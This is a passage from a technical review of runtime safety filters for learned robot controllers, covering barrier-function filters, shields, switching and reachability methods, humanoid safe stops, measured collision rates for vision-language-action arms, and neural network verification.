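whenever the robot obeys the rule. For the half-metre rule, h is the distance minus the limit, d − 0.5. Checking only whether h is still positive would be too late, since a robot 0.51 metres from someone and approaching at 0.8 metres per second passes that check. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

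dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The engineer chooses α, which must be positive. The condition allows h to fall quickly when the robot is far from the limit and h is large, but does not allow it to fall when the robot is at the limit and h is zero. If the condition holds at every moment, h never drops below h(0) · e^(−αt), where h(0) is its starting value. That curve shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so a robot that starts more than half a metre away stays more than half a metre away.

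Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed, by solving

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where u is the action that goes to the motors. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use this form to filter a vision-language-action model. It is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under linear limits, and a computer can solve a small one very quickly. With a single rule, the solution is the same projection formula that HardNet uses inside a network. Here it sits outside, and the network need never have trained with it.

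Suppose the network proposes driving straight at a person at 0.8 metres per second. If the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the robot's approach speed u, so dh/dt is −u. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ d − 0.5

When the robot is 1.0 metre from the person, the filter cuts the proposed approach speed from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.7 metres, it cuts the same proposal to 0.2, but would let a proposal of 0.1 through unchanged. If the robot starts at 1.0 metre and the proposed speed stays at 0.8, the gap is 0.68 metres after one second and 0.57 after two. The filter restricts only motion towards the person, so if the network also proposes 0.3 metres per second sideways, the robot keeps all of that sideways speed and can go round the person.

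α works like p in the car-merging example for BarrierNet. With α at 1, the filter starts slowing the robot from 0.8 metres per second when the gap is 1.3 metres. With α at 2, it would start at 0.9 metres and slow the robot more sharply.

### A moving person and a wrong measurement

If the person walks towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the gap closes at u + 0.3, so the condition becomes u ≤ d − 0.8. The table compares the highest approach speed allowed in this case, in the original case, and when the person stands still but the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.1 metres. A negative speed means the robot has to back away.

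| True distance (m) | Person still | Person approaching, speed included | Person still, distance overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

If the engineer leaves out the person's speed, the filter still lets the robot approach at 0.5 metres per second when the person is 1.0 metre away. The gap between them closes at 0.8 metres per second at first and falls below the limit after about one second. The filter then makes the robot back away, faster as the person gets nearer, until both are moving at the same speed, 0.2 metres apart.

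With the measurement error alone, the robot creeps forward until the sensor reads 0.5 metres, when the true distance is 0.4 metres. An engineer can correct for this by adding the largest expected error to the limit, as ISO's formula does with Z_d. If both mistakes occur together, the gap settles at 0.1 metres.

Even a perfect filter can't keep the robot half a metre from a person who walks up to it when it has no room to retreat. The ISO formula avoids this problem by requiring the robot to be standing still by the time the person arrives. Other distance rules would be better written this way too, because a robot can always obey a limit on its own movement, provided it can stop.

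The calculations so far also assume that the robot can change speed instantly. Parma and colleagues instead define h as the smallest gap that would occur if the arm started an emergency stop now, minus a margin. An arm 1.0 metre from a stationary person, approaching at 0.8 metres per second with the reaction time and brakes given above, would travel another 0.25 metres before stopping. With a half-metre margin, h is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the arm could stop instantly. Their version also uses the person's measured acceleration. In a test on a real arm, h still fell below zero when someone moved in fast, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough.

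### Why the controller can be almost anything

The quadratic program does not depend on how the controller arrived at u_proposed, which could be a weighted sum of spikes, the output of a conventional network, or a command from a model whose maker discloses nothing. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) say in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that safety filters can in theory correct any policy. An inspector can check h, α and the braking figures without seeing the controller's weights. The half-metre limit and the brakes stay the same even if plasticity changes the controller's connections.

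The filter must keep up with the controller. The small quadrotor described earlier and the arm used by Parma and colleagues both need a command every 2 milliseconds. On the arm, the solver missed that deadline in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, and the robot repeated its previous command each time. Repeating a command for 2 milliseconds is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a manufacturer needs to specify what the robot does when the solver misses a deadline.

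A filter's independence from the controller also depends on where the filter acts. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) placed the filter above a learned walking network on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, where it adjusts the target velocity the network receives. At this level, the robot can be treated as a point that moves at the commanded velocity, whereas calculating safe torques for every joint would have required an accurate model of the whole body.

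The real robot doesn't follow its target exactly, so Yang and colleagues recorded the differences and trained a second network to predict them. At each discrete time step, their filter requires the expected value of h at the next step to be at least a set fraction of its present value. If the fraction is 0.9 and the margin is 0.5 metres, the expected margin at the next step must be at least 0.45 metres. This bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe region within a given number of steps.

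Yang and colleagues didn't need to look inside the walking network, but their bound depends on recordings of its behavior. If the network kept learning after they recorded it, the predicted differences could become wrong, and then the bound would no longer hold. A filter that acts directly on the motor commands doesn't have this weakness, but it needs a better model of the body.

### Other ways to build the layer

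Barrier functions suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance. Other rules concern the order of events, for example "do not enter the operating theatre until a nurse has confirmed that it is free". Engineers can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". An algorithm can then turn the rule into a shield. A shield restricts or overwrites a controller's actions (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*).

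The algorithm treats the problem as a game on a finite list of states. The controller picks an action, then the environment picks the worst result that action could have. The algorithm first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. While the robot runs, the shield forbids exactly the actions that could lead to a marked state.

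For example, a cart on a row of cells might be able to change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it is three cells from a wall and moving at three cells per step, it has broken no rule yet, but it will hit the wall even if it slows to two and then to one. The algorithm marks that state. When the cart is six cells away and moving at two cells per step, the shield lets it slow down or hold its speed but stops it from speeding up to three, which would put it in the marked state.

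Cano and colleagues prove that a shield must store one past position to enforce a limit on speed, two for a limit on acceleration, and three for a limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). With 100 possible positions, the shield must cover 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 histories respectively. Shields are therefore the better choice when the robot has a manageable number of distinct situations and the rule restricts the order in which things may happen, but they are poorly suited to the continuous motion of an arm.

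Another design, called a Simplex architecture, leaves the network in full control until the last safe moment, then hands over to a simple backup controller. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe after the network's next action, and switches to the backup if it couldn't. The robot in the earlier example, approaching at 0.8 metres per second, needs about 0.25 metres to react and stop, so the monitor must switch by the time the gap is 0.75 metres. Until then the network drives the robot at full speed, whereas the barrier filter with α at 1 starts slowing the robot at 1.3 metres.

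Switching is the natural choice when the backup is simple, such as applying the brakes, because an assessor then has very little to examine. Its weakness is that the backup takes over suddenly. Nakamura and colleagues describe a switching filter that stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also from lifting the bag. The backup also has to be more trustworthy than the main controller. Yang and colleagues point out that a learned backup is just as unpredictable as the main controller outside the conditions it trained on.

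A reachability-based filter works out in advance which states the robot can still be saved from. Nakamura and colleagues give the calculation as

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

where ℓ(s) is the safety margin in the present state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is then the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For a robot approaching a stationary person, with brakes of 2.5 metres per second squared and no reaction delay, V is d − 0.5 − v²/5. At a distance of 1.0 metre and a speed of 0.8 metres per second, V is 0.37. At 1.6 metres per second it is −0.01, so the robot will break the half-metre rule whatever it does, although it is still twice as far away as the rule requires.

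This method finds the largest possible set of safe states, so it doesn't interfere more than it has to. But the computation becomes impractical for robots with many state variables. A grid with 100 values each for distance and speed has 10,000 points, while the same grid for the 14 state variables of a seven-jointed arm has 10²⁸. Neural networks can approximate V for such robots, but the formal guarantee is lost. Exact reachability is therefore most useful for vehicles and other machines with only a few state variables. Where V is available, it can also serve as the h of a barrier filter, so the engineer doesn't have to find a suitable function by hand.

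Predictive filters plan while the robot runs. At each step, the filter looks for a short sequence of commands that starts with the proposed action and ends in a safe state, such as standing still, without breaking a rule on the way. In the same approach at 0.8 metres per second, the filter makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. When the robot is 0.80 metres away, one more step and a full stop would leave a gap of 0.59 metres, so the filter allows the action. At 0.72 metres, they would leave 0.51 metres, which is still enough. At 0.64 metres, they would leave only 0.43 metres, so the filter slows the robot or carries out the braking plan it found one step earlier.

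Predictive control copes well with several rules at once, for instance when an arm must avoid two people and a shelf without exceeding its joint limits. Parma and colleagues acknowledge this strength but chose a barrier function because of the computing time prediction needs. That seems a sensible choice for a robot with one or two distance rules and a fast control loop.

### What every one of these methods assumes

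All of these filters depend on correct perception, just as the simple distance check described earlier does.

Safety filters also need a usable model of the robot. Suppose an engineer measures the braking deceleration of an empty robot arm at 2.5 metres per second squared, and a heavy load reduces it to 1.5. The distance needed to stop from 1 metre per second rises from 0.20 to 0.33 metres. The filter would keep using the old figure, and nothing in its calculations would reveal the error.

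The motors must also be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands. In the half-metre example, following the speed limit exactly requires braking at α times the current speed. At 0.8 metres per second and an α of 5, that is 4 metres per second squared, much more than brakes limited to 2.5 can deliver. The engineer would have to keep α below about 3.1, or build the braking distance into h as Parma and colleagues do.

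Finally, the robot needs something safe to do when no action is permitted. Suppose one person is 0.7 metres in front of a mobile robot and another is 0.7 metres behind it, both walking towards it at 0.3 metres per second. The robot must back away from the first person at 0.1 metres per second or more and move forward, away from the second, at least as fast, but no command can do both. When the solver on the arm finds no permitted action, Parma and colleagues have the arm brake as hard as it can, which is reasonable for an arm bolted in place.

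A fallback that is usually safe may be harmful in a particular situation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe how a self-driving taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street. The car's perception system had misread the situation, and its planner pulled over, normally a cautious move, when it should have stayed where it was.

### Robots that fall when they stop

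Cutting the power is a safe last resort for a factory arm, whose brakes hold it still without any computation, but it makes a two-legged robot fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap, because conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is safe.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. When a light curtain detects someone entering from the open side, a safety computer issues a stop command, which reaches the robot wirelessly. Detection, computation and normal wireless transmission take at most about 0.1 seconds. The robot must then bring itself to a balanced standstill, which takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds.

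Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the work area, and the robot may be walking towards them. The 1.1 seconds assumes normal wireless delay. If the message took the full 0.19 seconds that the system tolerates before the robot halts by itself, the worst case would be closer to 1.3 seconds, and the person would cover about 2 metres.

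Stopping the robot faster might not help, because an abrupt stop can upset its balance and make it fall. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in the middle of a step it usually has to put the raised foot down first. The engineer therefore has to plan for the slowest stop, which begins with a foot in the air.

In twelve trials, Ding and colleagues cut the G1 robot's communication with the safety computer in four ways. The robot reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five. The pair of power switches in a conventional Siemens emergency stop has a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the G1's balance controller, which is proprietary and runs on a computer that isn't rated for safety.

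An operator can reduce the risk by limiting the walking speed and keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall. A monitor can also predict whether the robot can still stop safely, and step in before a safe stop becomes impossible. However, the monitor that Ding and colleagues discuss is itself a trained network and gives only a probability.

When the filter on a walking humanoid reduces the target velocity to zero, the walking network still has to bring the robot to a halt and keep it upright. This undermines the claim that a filter works with any controller. A manufacturer can treat the network as a black box while the filter is only steering the robot around people, but if the robot's safe state is standing still, someone has to show that the network can keep it standing.

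## How well do safety layers work on real learned controllers?

The proofs behind safety filters assume accurate information about where everything is and how the robot moves. In a cluttered scene, the filter has only estimates of both, so the proofs can't establish how often the robot will break a rule. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens with and without a filter. They worked mostly in simulation, on robot arms driven by vision-language-action models, and nearly always tested the same simple rule, that the arm must not disturb anything that isn't part of its task.

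### Simulated arms in cluttered scenes

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter to π0.5 and built the SafeLIBERO benchmark to test it. The benchmark has 16 tasks and 32 scenes, two for each task, with an obstacle next to the target object in one and across the arm's path in the other. A full test consists of 50 runs of each scene, or 1,600 runs in total.

Before a run starts, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector locates the carton in the image, depth cameras capture it as a cloud of points, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the filter corrects the arm's commands as described earlier.

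The filter reduced the share of runs in which the arm hit the obstacle from 82.9 to 31.1 per cent. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, even though the filter can only restrict the arm. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent with the filter.

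*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for the same filter scene by scene. Across eight scenes with different target objects, the arm avoided collisions in 32 to 100 per cent of runs, a spread that the averages don't show. In the worst scene it still completed the task in 92 per cent of runs, so in at least 60 per cent of runs it finished the task but also had a collision.

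Hu and colleagues' filter locates the obstacle once, at the start. Three filters from 2026 go further:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, update the position of every object 20 times a second.
- Agarwal follows a moving hazard by tracking the shift of its pixels, and guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper.
- Wilkinson and colleagues divide the space around the robot into small cells, mark each as occupied or free, and compute a barrier function that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding.

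The table gives percentages of runs, first without the filter and then with it. All of the tests used π0.5.

| Filter and obstacles | Runs per condition | Collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still | 1,600 | 82.9 → 31.1 | 57.8 → 67.5 | – |
| Park and colleagues, still | 1,600 | 82.3 → 27.4 | 56.4 → 69.3 | 15.8 → 56.8 |
| Park and colleagues, moving | 800 | 76.3 → 26.9 | 69.4 → 69.1 | 21.4 → 55.8 |
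| Agarwal, still | 1,600 | 83.4 → 27.0 | 60.0 → 60.3 | 15.1 → 51.7 |
| Agarwal, moving | 3,744 | 65.6 → 27.3 | 62.9 → 61.4 | 29.4 → 50.4 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still | 1,600 | 76.9 → 8.8 | 49.1 → 55.5 | 18.3 → 52.1 |

The studies define a collision differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But within each row, the filter removes more than half of the collisions with little or no drop in completed tasks. The last column, which matters most to a buyer, shows that even with a filter, the robot fails to finish cleanly in more than four runs out of ten.

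Guarding more of the robot's body reduces collisions but doesn't necessarily help it complete more tasks safely. Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran the VLSA filter under their own test conditions, and the robot collided in 27.0 per cent of runs, about three times as often as with their full-body filter. Yet it completed nearly the same share of tasks without a collision under both filters, 54.4 per cent with VLSA and 52.1 per cent with the full-body filter.

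A safety filter does little to prevent collisions with moving obstacles if its information about their positions is out of date. Park and colleagues tested a filter that knew the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. With moving obstacles, the arm collided in 70.8 per cent of runs, compared with 76.3 per cent with no filter.

### What gets past the filter

Hu and colleagues attribute most of their remaining collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may get the right object's position wrong. A clean-up step also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which can make the ellipsoid that represents an object smaller than the object itself. Their filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can also collide with objects.

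Agarwal measured how much perception matters by giving a filter the exact shape and position of the hazard, which no real robot would have. Collisions fell from 25.2 to 14.4 per cent with still objects, but only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent with an object that moved 30 centimetres. Better cameras would therefore prevent less than half of the remaining collisions with still objects and less than a fifth of those with the moving object.

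The others probably have several causes. Agarwal's filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the joints will move. It also ignores the hazard's speed, the same omission as in the earlier example of an approaching person. When no permitted action exists, the software executes the network's original command and records that it did so, whereas Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm. Executing the command may be acceptable in an experiment with bottles, but it would be hard to defend near people.

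The safety filter also needs to account for any object the robot is carrying. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their calculation, the collision rate rose from 8.8 to 23.3 per cent. Their figures somewhat overstate the filter's performance, because the simulator supplied noiseless depth readings.

Most of these collisions are minor. Agarwal counts one whenever the hazard moves more than a millimetre. In the tests with still objects, the arm typically pushed the hazard 148 millimetres without the filter, and 33 millimetres in the collisions that still happened with it. In the six tests that varied the hazard's motion, the collision rate falls from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent if only recorded contacts between the arm and the hazard are counted.

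Every filter of this kind must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it would stop the arm from picking anything up. Park and colleagues get this information from the controller, π0.5. They found that the activity of one attention head, a small component of the controller, shows which object the arm is about to reach for. The filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it exempts nothing.

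This is clever and takes less than a millisecond, but it makes the safety layer less independent of the network, and that independence was a reason to have a separate layer. If the network mistakes a person's hand for the cup and reaches for it, the filter may exempt the hand. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is only as good as the model it reads, so an inspector would have to examine the network as well as the filter.

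### Trials on physical robots

Counts from physical robots are much smaller. The next table gives numbers of trials, again without the filter and then with it. Agarwal ran the first test and Huang and colleagues ran the next four, all with the rule that the robot must avoid touching an obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues ran the last two, where the rule was to avoid spilling.

| Robot and task | Controller | Trials per condition | Rule broken | Task completed |
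|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm places objects around a hand-carried hazard | π0.5 | 16 | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 |
| Franka arm puts a sponge in a basket | π0.5 | 20 | 20 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| Same task | GR00T N1.5 | 20 | 20 → 0 | 7 → 8 |
| Franka arm closes a drawer | π0.5 | 20 | 20 → 0 | 9 → 1 |
| Same task | GR00T N1.5 | 20 | 20 → 0 | 14 → 8 |
| Franka arm lifts an open bag of sweets, switching filter | Diffusion policy | 60 | 37 → 0 | 23 → 23 |
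| Same task, smooth filter | Diffusion policy | 60 | 37 → 0 | 23 → 48 |

GR00T N1.5 is another vision-language-action model. A diffusion policy is a network that produces each action by refining random noise step by step.

Agarwal's result is encouraging, but with three contacts in 16 trials, the true contact rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 46 per cent. Huang and colleagues ran 240 trials with the filter on and obstacles like those in the training data, and the arm never collided. If those trials are comparable, the true collision rate is probably below 1.3 per cent. The scenes were simple, usually with one still obstacle, which may explain why the filter did much better than in simulation.

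A safety engineer would want far stronger evidence before relying on such a filter to protect people. For the Siemens emergency stop described earlier, engineers count dangerous failures per billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a filter fails no more than once per million hours would take about three million hours without a failure. For now, it makes more sense to protect people with a scanner and a conventional stop, and to use these filters to keep the arm from breaking things.

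Other groups showed their filters working on hardware but published no counts of successes or failures. Hu and colleagues present a video of physical tests on two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues had a robot arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. These demonstrations show that the software can run fast enough on a real robot, but not how often it fails.

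The same is true of SHIELD, the filter that adjusts the target velocity of a walking Unitree G1 humanoid. Yang and colleagues tested it with two walking controllers, the manufacturer's and one they trained themselves. The rule was to walk past obstacles without touching them. An ordinary path planner let the robot brush against obstacles. A standard barrier filter either let it collide or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long. SHIELD got it past single and multiple obstacles, and later steered it around pedestrians outdoors. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed.

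The 100 counted trials used a simulated point moving through random obstacles, with random disturbances added to its motion. Violations stayed well below the target, but they were measured as a share of time steps, not trials. If one trial in 100 ended with 20 of its 2,000 steps inside an obstacle, the violation rate would be 0.01 per cent, even though 1 per cent of trials had ended in a collision.

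SHIELD's probability bound also weakens quickly over time. In the simulation it covers ten steps, or a tenth of a second. For a longer walk, Yang and colleagues add up the bounds for successive windows. With a 1 per cent risk in each window, the total reaches 100 per cent after ten seconds, and the bound then provides no guarantee. To limit the total risk to 1 per cent over an hour, an engineer would have to limit the risk in each window to about three in ten million, which would probably make the robot very cautious. The proof also covers only one obstacle at a time.

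### Safe but stuck

Without a filter, the arm in the bag experiment spilled the sweets in 37 of 60 trials. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 37 trials, so it completed no more lifts than before.

Nakamura and colleagues traced the problem to how the filter had learned to recognise a spill. They had trained a network to separate images labelled "spilled" from those labelled "not spilled". Such a network gives nearly the same score to every state until just before a spill, so the filter can't distinguish a slightly risky movement from a safe one. As a result, it intervenes late and takes over completely.

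They therefore penalised abrupt changes in the score during training, which made it fall gradually as a spill approached. They also trained the filter on movements the controller would attempt, as well as very cautious ones. The new filter could nudge the arm towards a safer grip. The arm lifted the bag in 48 trials and stalled in 12. Without the penalty on abrupt changes, the arm again stalled in 37.

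Even a smooth correction can take a controller into situations that its training recordings never covered. If the filter pushes the arm up and over an obstacle, the camera may show the table from a height that never appeared in training. Hu and colleagues saw the arm behave erratically in such positions and fail to recover. Agarwal also points out that π0.5 plans ten actions at a time and doesn't account for the filter's corrections until it plans the next ten.

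Huang and colleagues found the largest drop in task completion. In their tests, an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Without a filter, π0.5 collided every time but sometimes pushed through, completing 6 of 20 sponge tasks and 9 of 20 drawer tasks. With the filter, it completed one sponge task and one drawer task. Filters probably seemed to reduce completion much less in simulation because collisions there often ruined the task, so preventing them helped. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the arm could sometimes finish despite a collision, and the filter stopped it from pushing through.

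Their solution is to change the demonstrations and keep the filter the same. Each version of the controller learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 extra ones. In the basic version, the extra demonstrations also took the direct path. In the second, people guided the arm along curved or sideways paths with no obstacles present. In the third, they guided it over or around obstacles that blocked its path.

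| Tasks completed out of 20, with the filter and no collisions | Direct paths | Varied paths | Paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 8 | 14 | 18 |

The second version is useful because a developer can record varied paths without knowing what obstacles the robot will meet. The benefit also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 demonstrations of avoiding obstacles in the sponge task with 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent after direct demonstrations alone.

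π0.5 still needed the filter after the new training. In the sponge task without the filter, it avoided familiar obstacles in 80 per cent of trials after training on varied paths and in 65 per cent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter on, it avoided every obstacle.

A filter can enforce a rule without any help from the controller, but the robot stays useful only if training has prepared the controller for the filter's corrections. A maker therefore can't add a filter to a bought controller and expect the robot to work as before. Someone has to test the two together, and again whenever either changes.

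### Rules stated in words

The rule "do not spill" is not defined by a distance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lists other harms that are hard to reduce to a measurement, such as toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface. Nakamura and colleagues needed a new set of labelled images for one rule of this kind, so Tabbara and colleagues tried to build a filter that accepts any rule as text.

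One safety filter is a trained network that receives the camera images, the written rule and a proposed action, and estimates how close that action will bring the robot to breaking the rule. If it predicts the action will bring the robot too close, it samples other actions and chooses the acceptable one nearest to the original. In tests where the robot moved objects, wiped a table and stacked blocks, the filter reduced violations, but by less for rules it hadn't seen in training.

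Training such a filter requires a way to recognise violations. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models as judges, giving them images from two cameras and a written rule about objects to avoid. Any disturbance of those objects counted as a violation, even if the robot pushed something else into them. In further tests, the models had to choose the safer of two states or find a violation in a short clip.

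The images came from 5,000 simulated runs, 88.6 per cent of which contained at least one violation. A judge that always answered "violation" would be correct on 88.6 per cent of these runs, but it would be useless on a robot because it would never let the arm move. Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to know both how many violations it misses and how many safe actions it rejects. The leading models also had trouble with the injury videos described earlier, which is another reason for caution.

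Such a filter is also harder to inspect than one that measures distance, because a trained network decides how the written rule applies.

### A spiking controller with a supervisor

All of the controllers so far were conventional networks. Kaczmarek's poster for an AAAI 2026 workshop, *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, reports a test of a spiking network. The network ran on Akida, a neuromorphic chip made by BrainChip, while a supervisor with fixed rules ran on a separate microcontroller. On every pass through the control loop, the supervisor checked whether the proposed action would take the system outside a defined safe range. If so, it substituted a safe manoeuvre and logged the intervention.

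Kaczmarek tested the system with faulty sensors, poor communication links, simulated radiation damage, spikes shifted by up to 4 milliseconds, and lidar readings altered to mislead the network.

| Measure | Spiking network with supervisor | Plain spiking network | Conventional network with memory (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 92% | 43% | 35% |
| Successful lidar attacks | 22.4% | 78.1% | 85.6% |
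| Response time, 99th percentile | 4.8 ms | over 30 ms | over 40 ms |
| Energy per decision | 45 µJ | 67 µJ | 8,500 µJ |
| Unmitigated violations | 0 | – | – |

The table doesn't show that the supervisor caused the rise from 43 to 92 per cent. The full system also responded at least six times faster than the plain spiking network and used a third less energy. An extra check can't speed up the network it is checking, so the two systems must have differed in other ways. A fair test would run the same network on the same chip with and without the supervisor.

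The zero is also hard to interpret. The poster gives no violation counts for the other two systems and no number of trials, and doesn't identify the robot or its mission. "Unmitigated" presumably excludes cases where the supervisor stepped in. If so, the zero means that the supervisor responded whenever it should have, but doesn't measure how close the system came to harm.

The design itself is sound and, like the filters described earlier, would work with any kind of network. The supervisor's log could also help a manufacturer meet the Machinery Regulation's recording requirement.

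Kaczmarek also asked 90 people to diagnose faults, some with explanations of the network's behaviour and some without. Accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent without an explanation to 88.5 per cent with the best kind, while trust rose from 2.8 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust the system less when it is wrong, and these averages don't show whether they did.

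### Can a simple checker judge a more capable controller?

All of these designs face a general objection. A safety layer is much simpler than the controller it supervises, so a capable controller will sometimes propose a good action that the layer can't recognise as good. If the layer blocks every action it can't recognise as good, the robot is limited to the actions it can, and the money spent on a better controller is wasted. If the layer lets unrecognised actions through, it offers no protection when one of them is unsafe.

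Suppose a beginner has to approve every move a chess grandmaster makes. If the beginner blocks each move that looks like a mistake, the grandmaster will soon play like a beginner. But the beginner can reliably block illegal moves without weakening the grandmaster's play, because recognizing them requires only the rules of chess.

To enforce a distance rule, the filter only has to check whether a path comes too close to somebody, not whether it is the best way to the cup. Measuring a gap is much easier than planning a task. On Agarwal's hardware, planning ten actions took 7.86 joules, while checking all ten took about 0.19. The results in simulation also count against the objection, since task completion mostly held steady or rose when the filter was on. Huang and colleagues did find losses, but these arose because the controller hadn't learned to use the safe routes that the filter allowed,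 and better demonstrations recovered most of the loss.

Safety layers therefore work well for limits on distance, speed, force and working area, provided the robot can measure the quantity and has a safe action to take when the check fails. Most rules in industrial safety standards are of these kinds.

Safety layers work less well when the rule depends on what the robot is meant to be doing. To enforce "Don't touch anything except the target," the checker must not only measure distances but also know which object is the target, which is part of understanding the task. In Agarwal's system, naming and locating the hazard at the start of a run took about 71 joules, as much as some 3,700 checks. In six of 624 runs, the system chose a plausible but wrong name, so the check worked correctly but guarded the wrong object.

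To enforce rules about consequences, such as not spilling or not leaving a stack unstable, a checker has to predict what an action will do. Nakamura and colleagues showed that a trained checker can do this for one bag of sweets. But it had to learn how bags behave, so it was no longer simple, and they offer no formal guarantee that it is right. Such a checker can handle these rules better than a simple one, but using it again means trusting a trained network.

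The objection is strongest where applying the rule takes judgement. Whether a robot may hand a knife to a nurse depends on how it holds the knife, whether the nurse is ready and why the nurse wants it. A checker that measures only distance must either forbid every handover or allow some dangerous ones. A checker that can tell safe handovers from dangerous ones needs much the same understanding as the controller. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by narrowing the task, for example by having the robot put the knife on a tray and back away before the nurse reaches for it. The checker then only has to measure distances, but the robot can't hand a knife directly to anyone.

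## Can a controller be proved to obey a rule before it is used?

Trials of a safety layer produce a rate, such as three contacts in 16 attempts. Formal verification aims for a proof that covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones. Each proof applies only to one network with fixed weights, one range of inputs and one property of the output. It no longer applies if any of these changes, as the weights do when a controller learns after delivery.

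### A proof about two neurons

The following network reads the distance d to the nearest person, in metres, and sets the robot's approach speed v, in metres per second:

v = max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, d − 1.3)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type of neuron in conventional networks. It outputs a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

Suppose the rule is that the robot must not approach anyone within half a metre. For every distance d from 0 to 0.5, both sums are zero or negative, so both neurons output 0 and v is 0. This proves that the controller obeys the rule at all of the infinitely many distances in that range.

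A second rule might be that v must never exceed 0.8 when d is between 0 and 3. The quickest check bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.5 and the second's between 0 and 1.7, so v lies between −1.7 and 2.5. This range is correct but too wide to prove the rule, because it allows combinations that can't occur, such as the first neuron at its highest while the second is at 0.

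The remedy is to split the range at 1.3 metres, where the second neuron switches on. Below that distance, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 0.8, so v is at most 0.8. Above it, both neurons are on, and v = (d − 0.5) − (d − 1.3) = 0.8. The rule therefore holds across the whole range.

Modern verifiers combine the same two steps, bounding and splitting. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, computes bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Verification is difficult because each neuron can be on or off, so a network of n neurons may have as many as 2ⁿ cases.

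### Aircraft networks and logic puzzles

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and tried it on networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks are still a standard test, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each has five inputs and 300 neurons, which can be on or off in up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

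The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 properties and finding inputs that violated the other 47. These counterexamples are also useful because they show engineers specific situations to fix.

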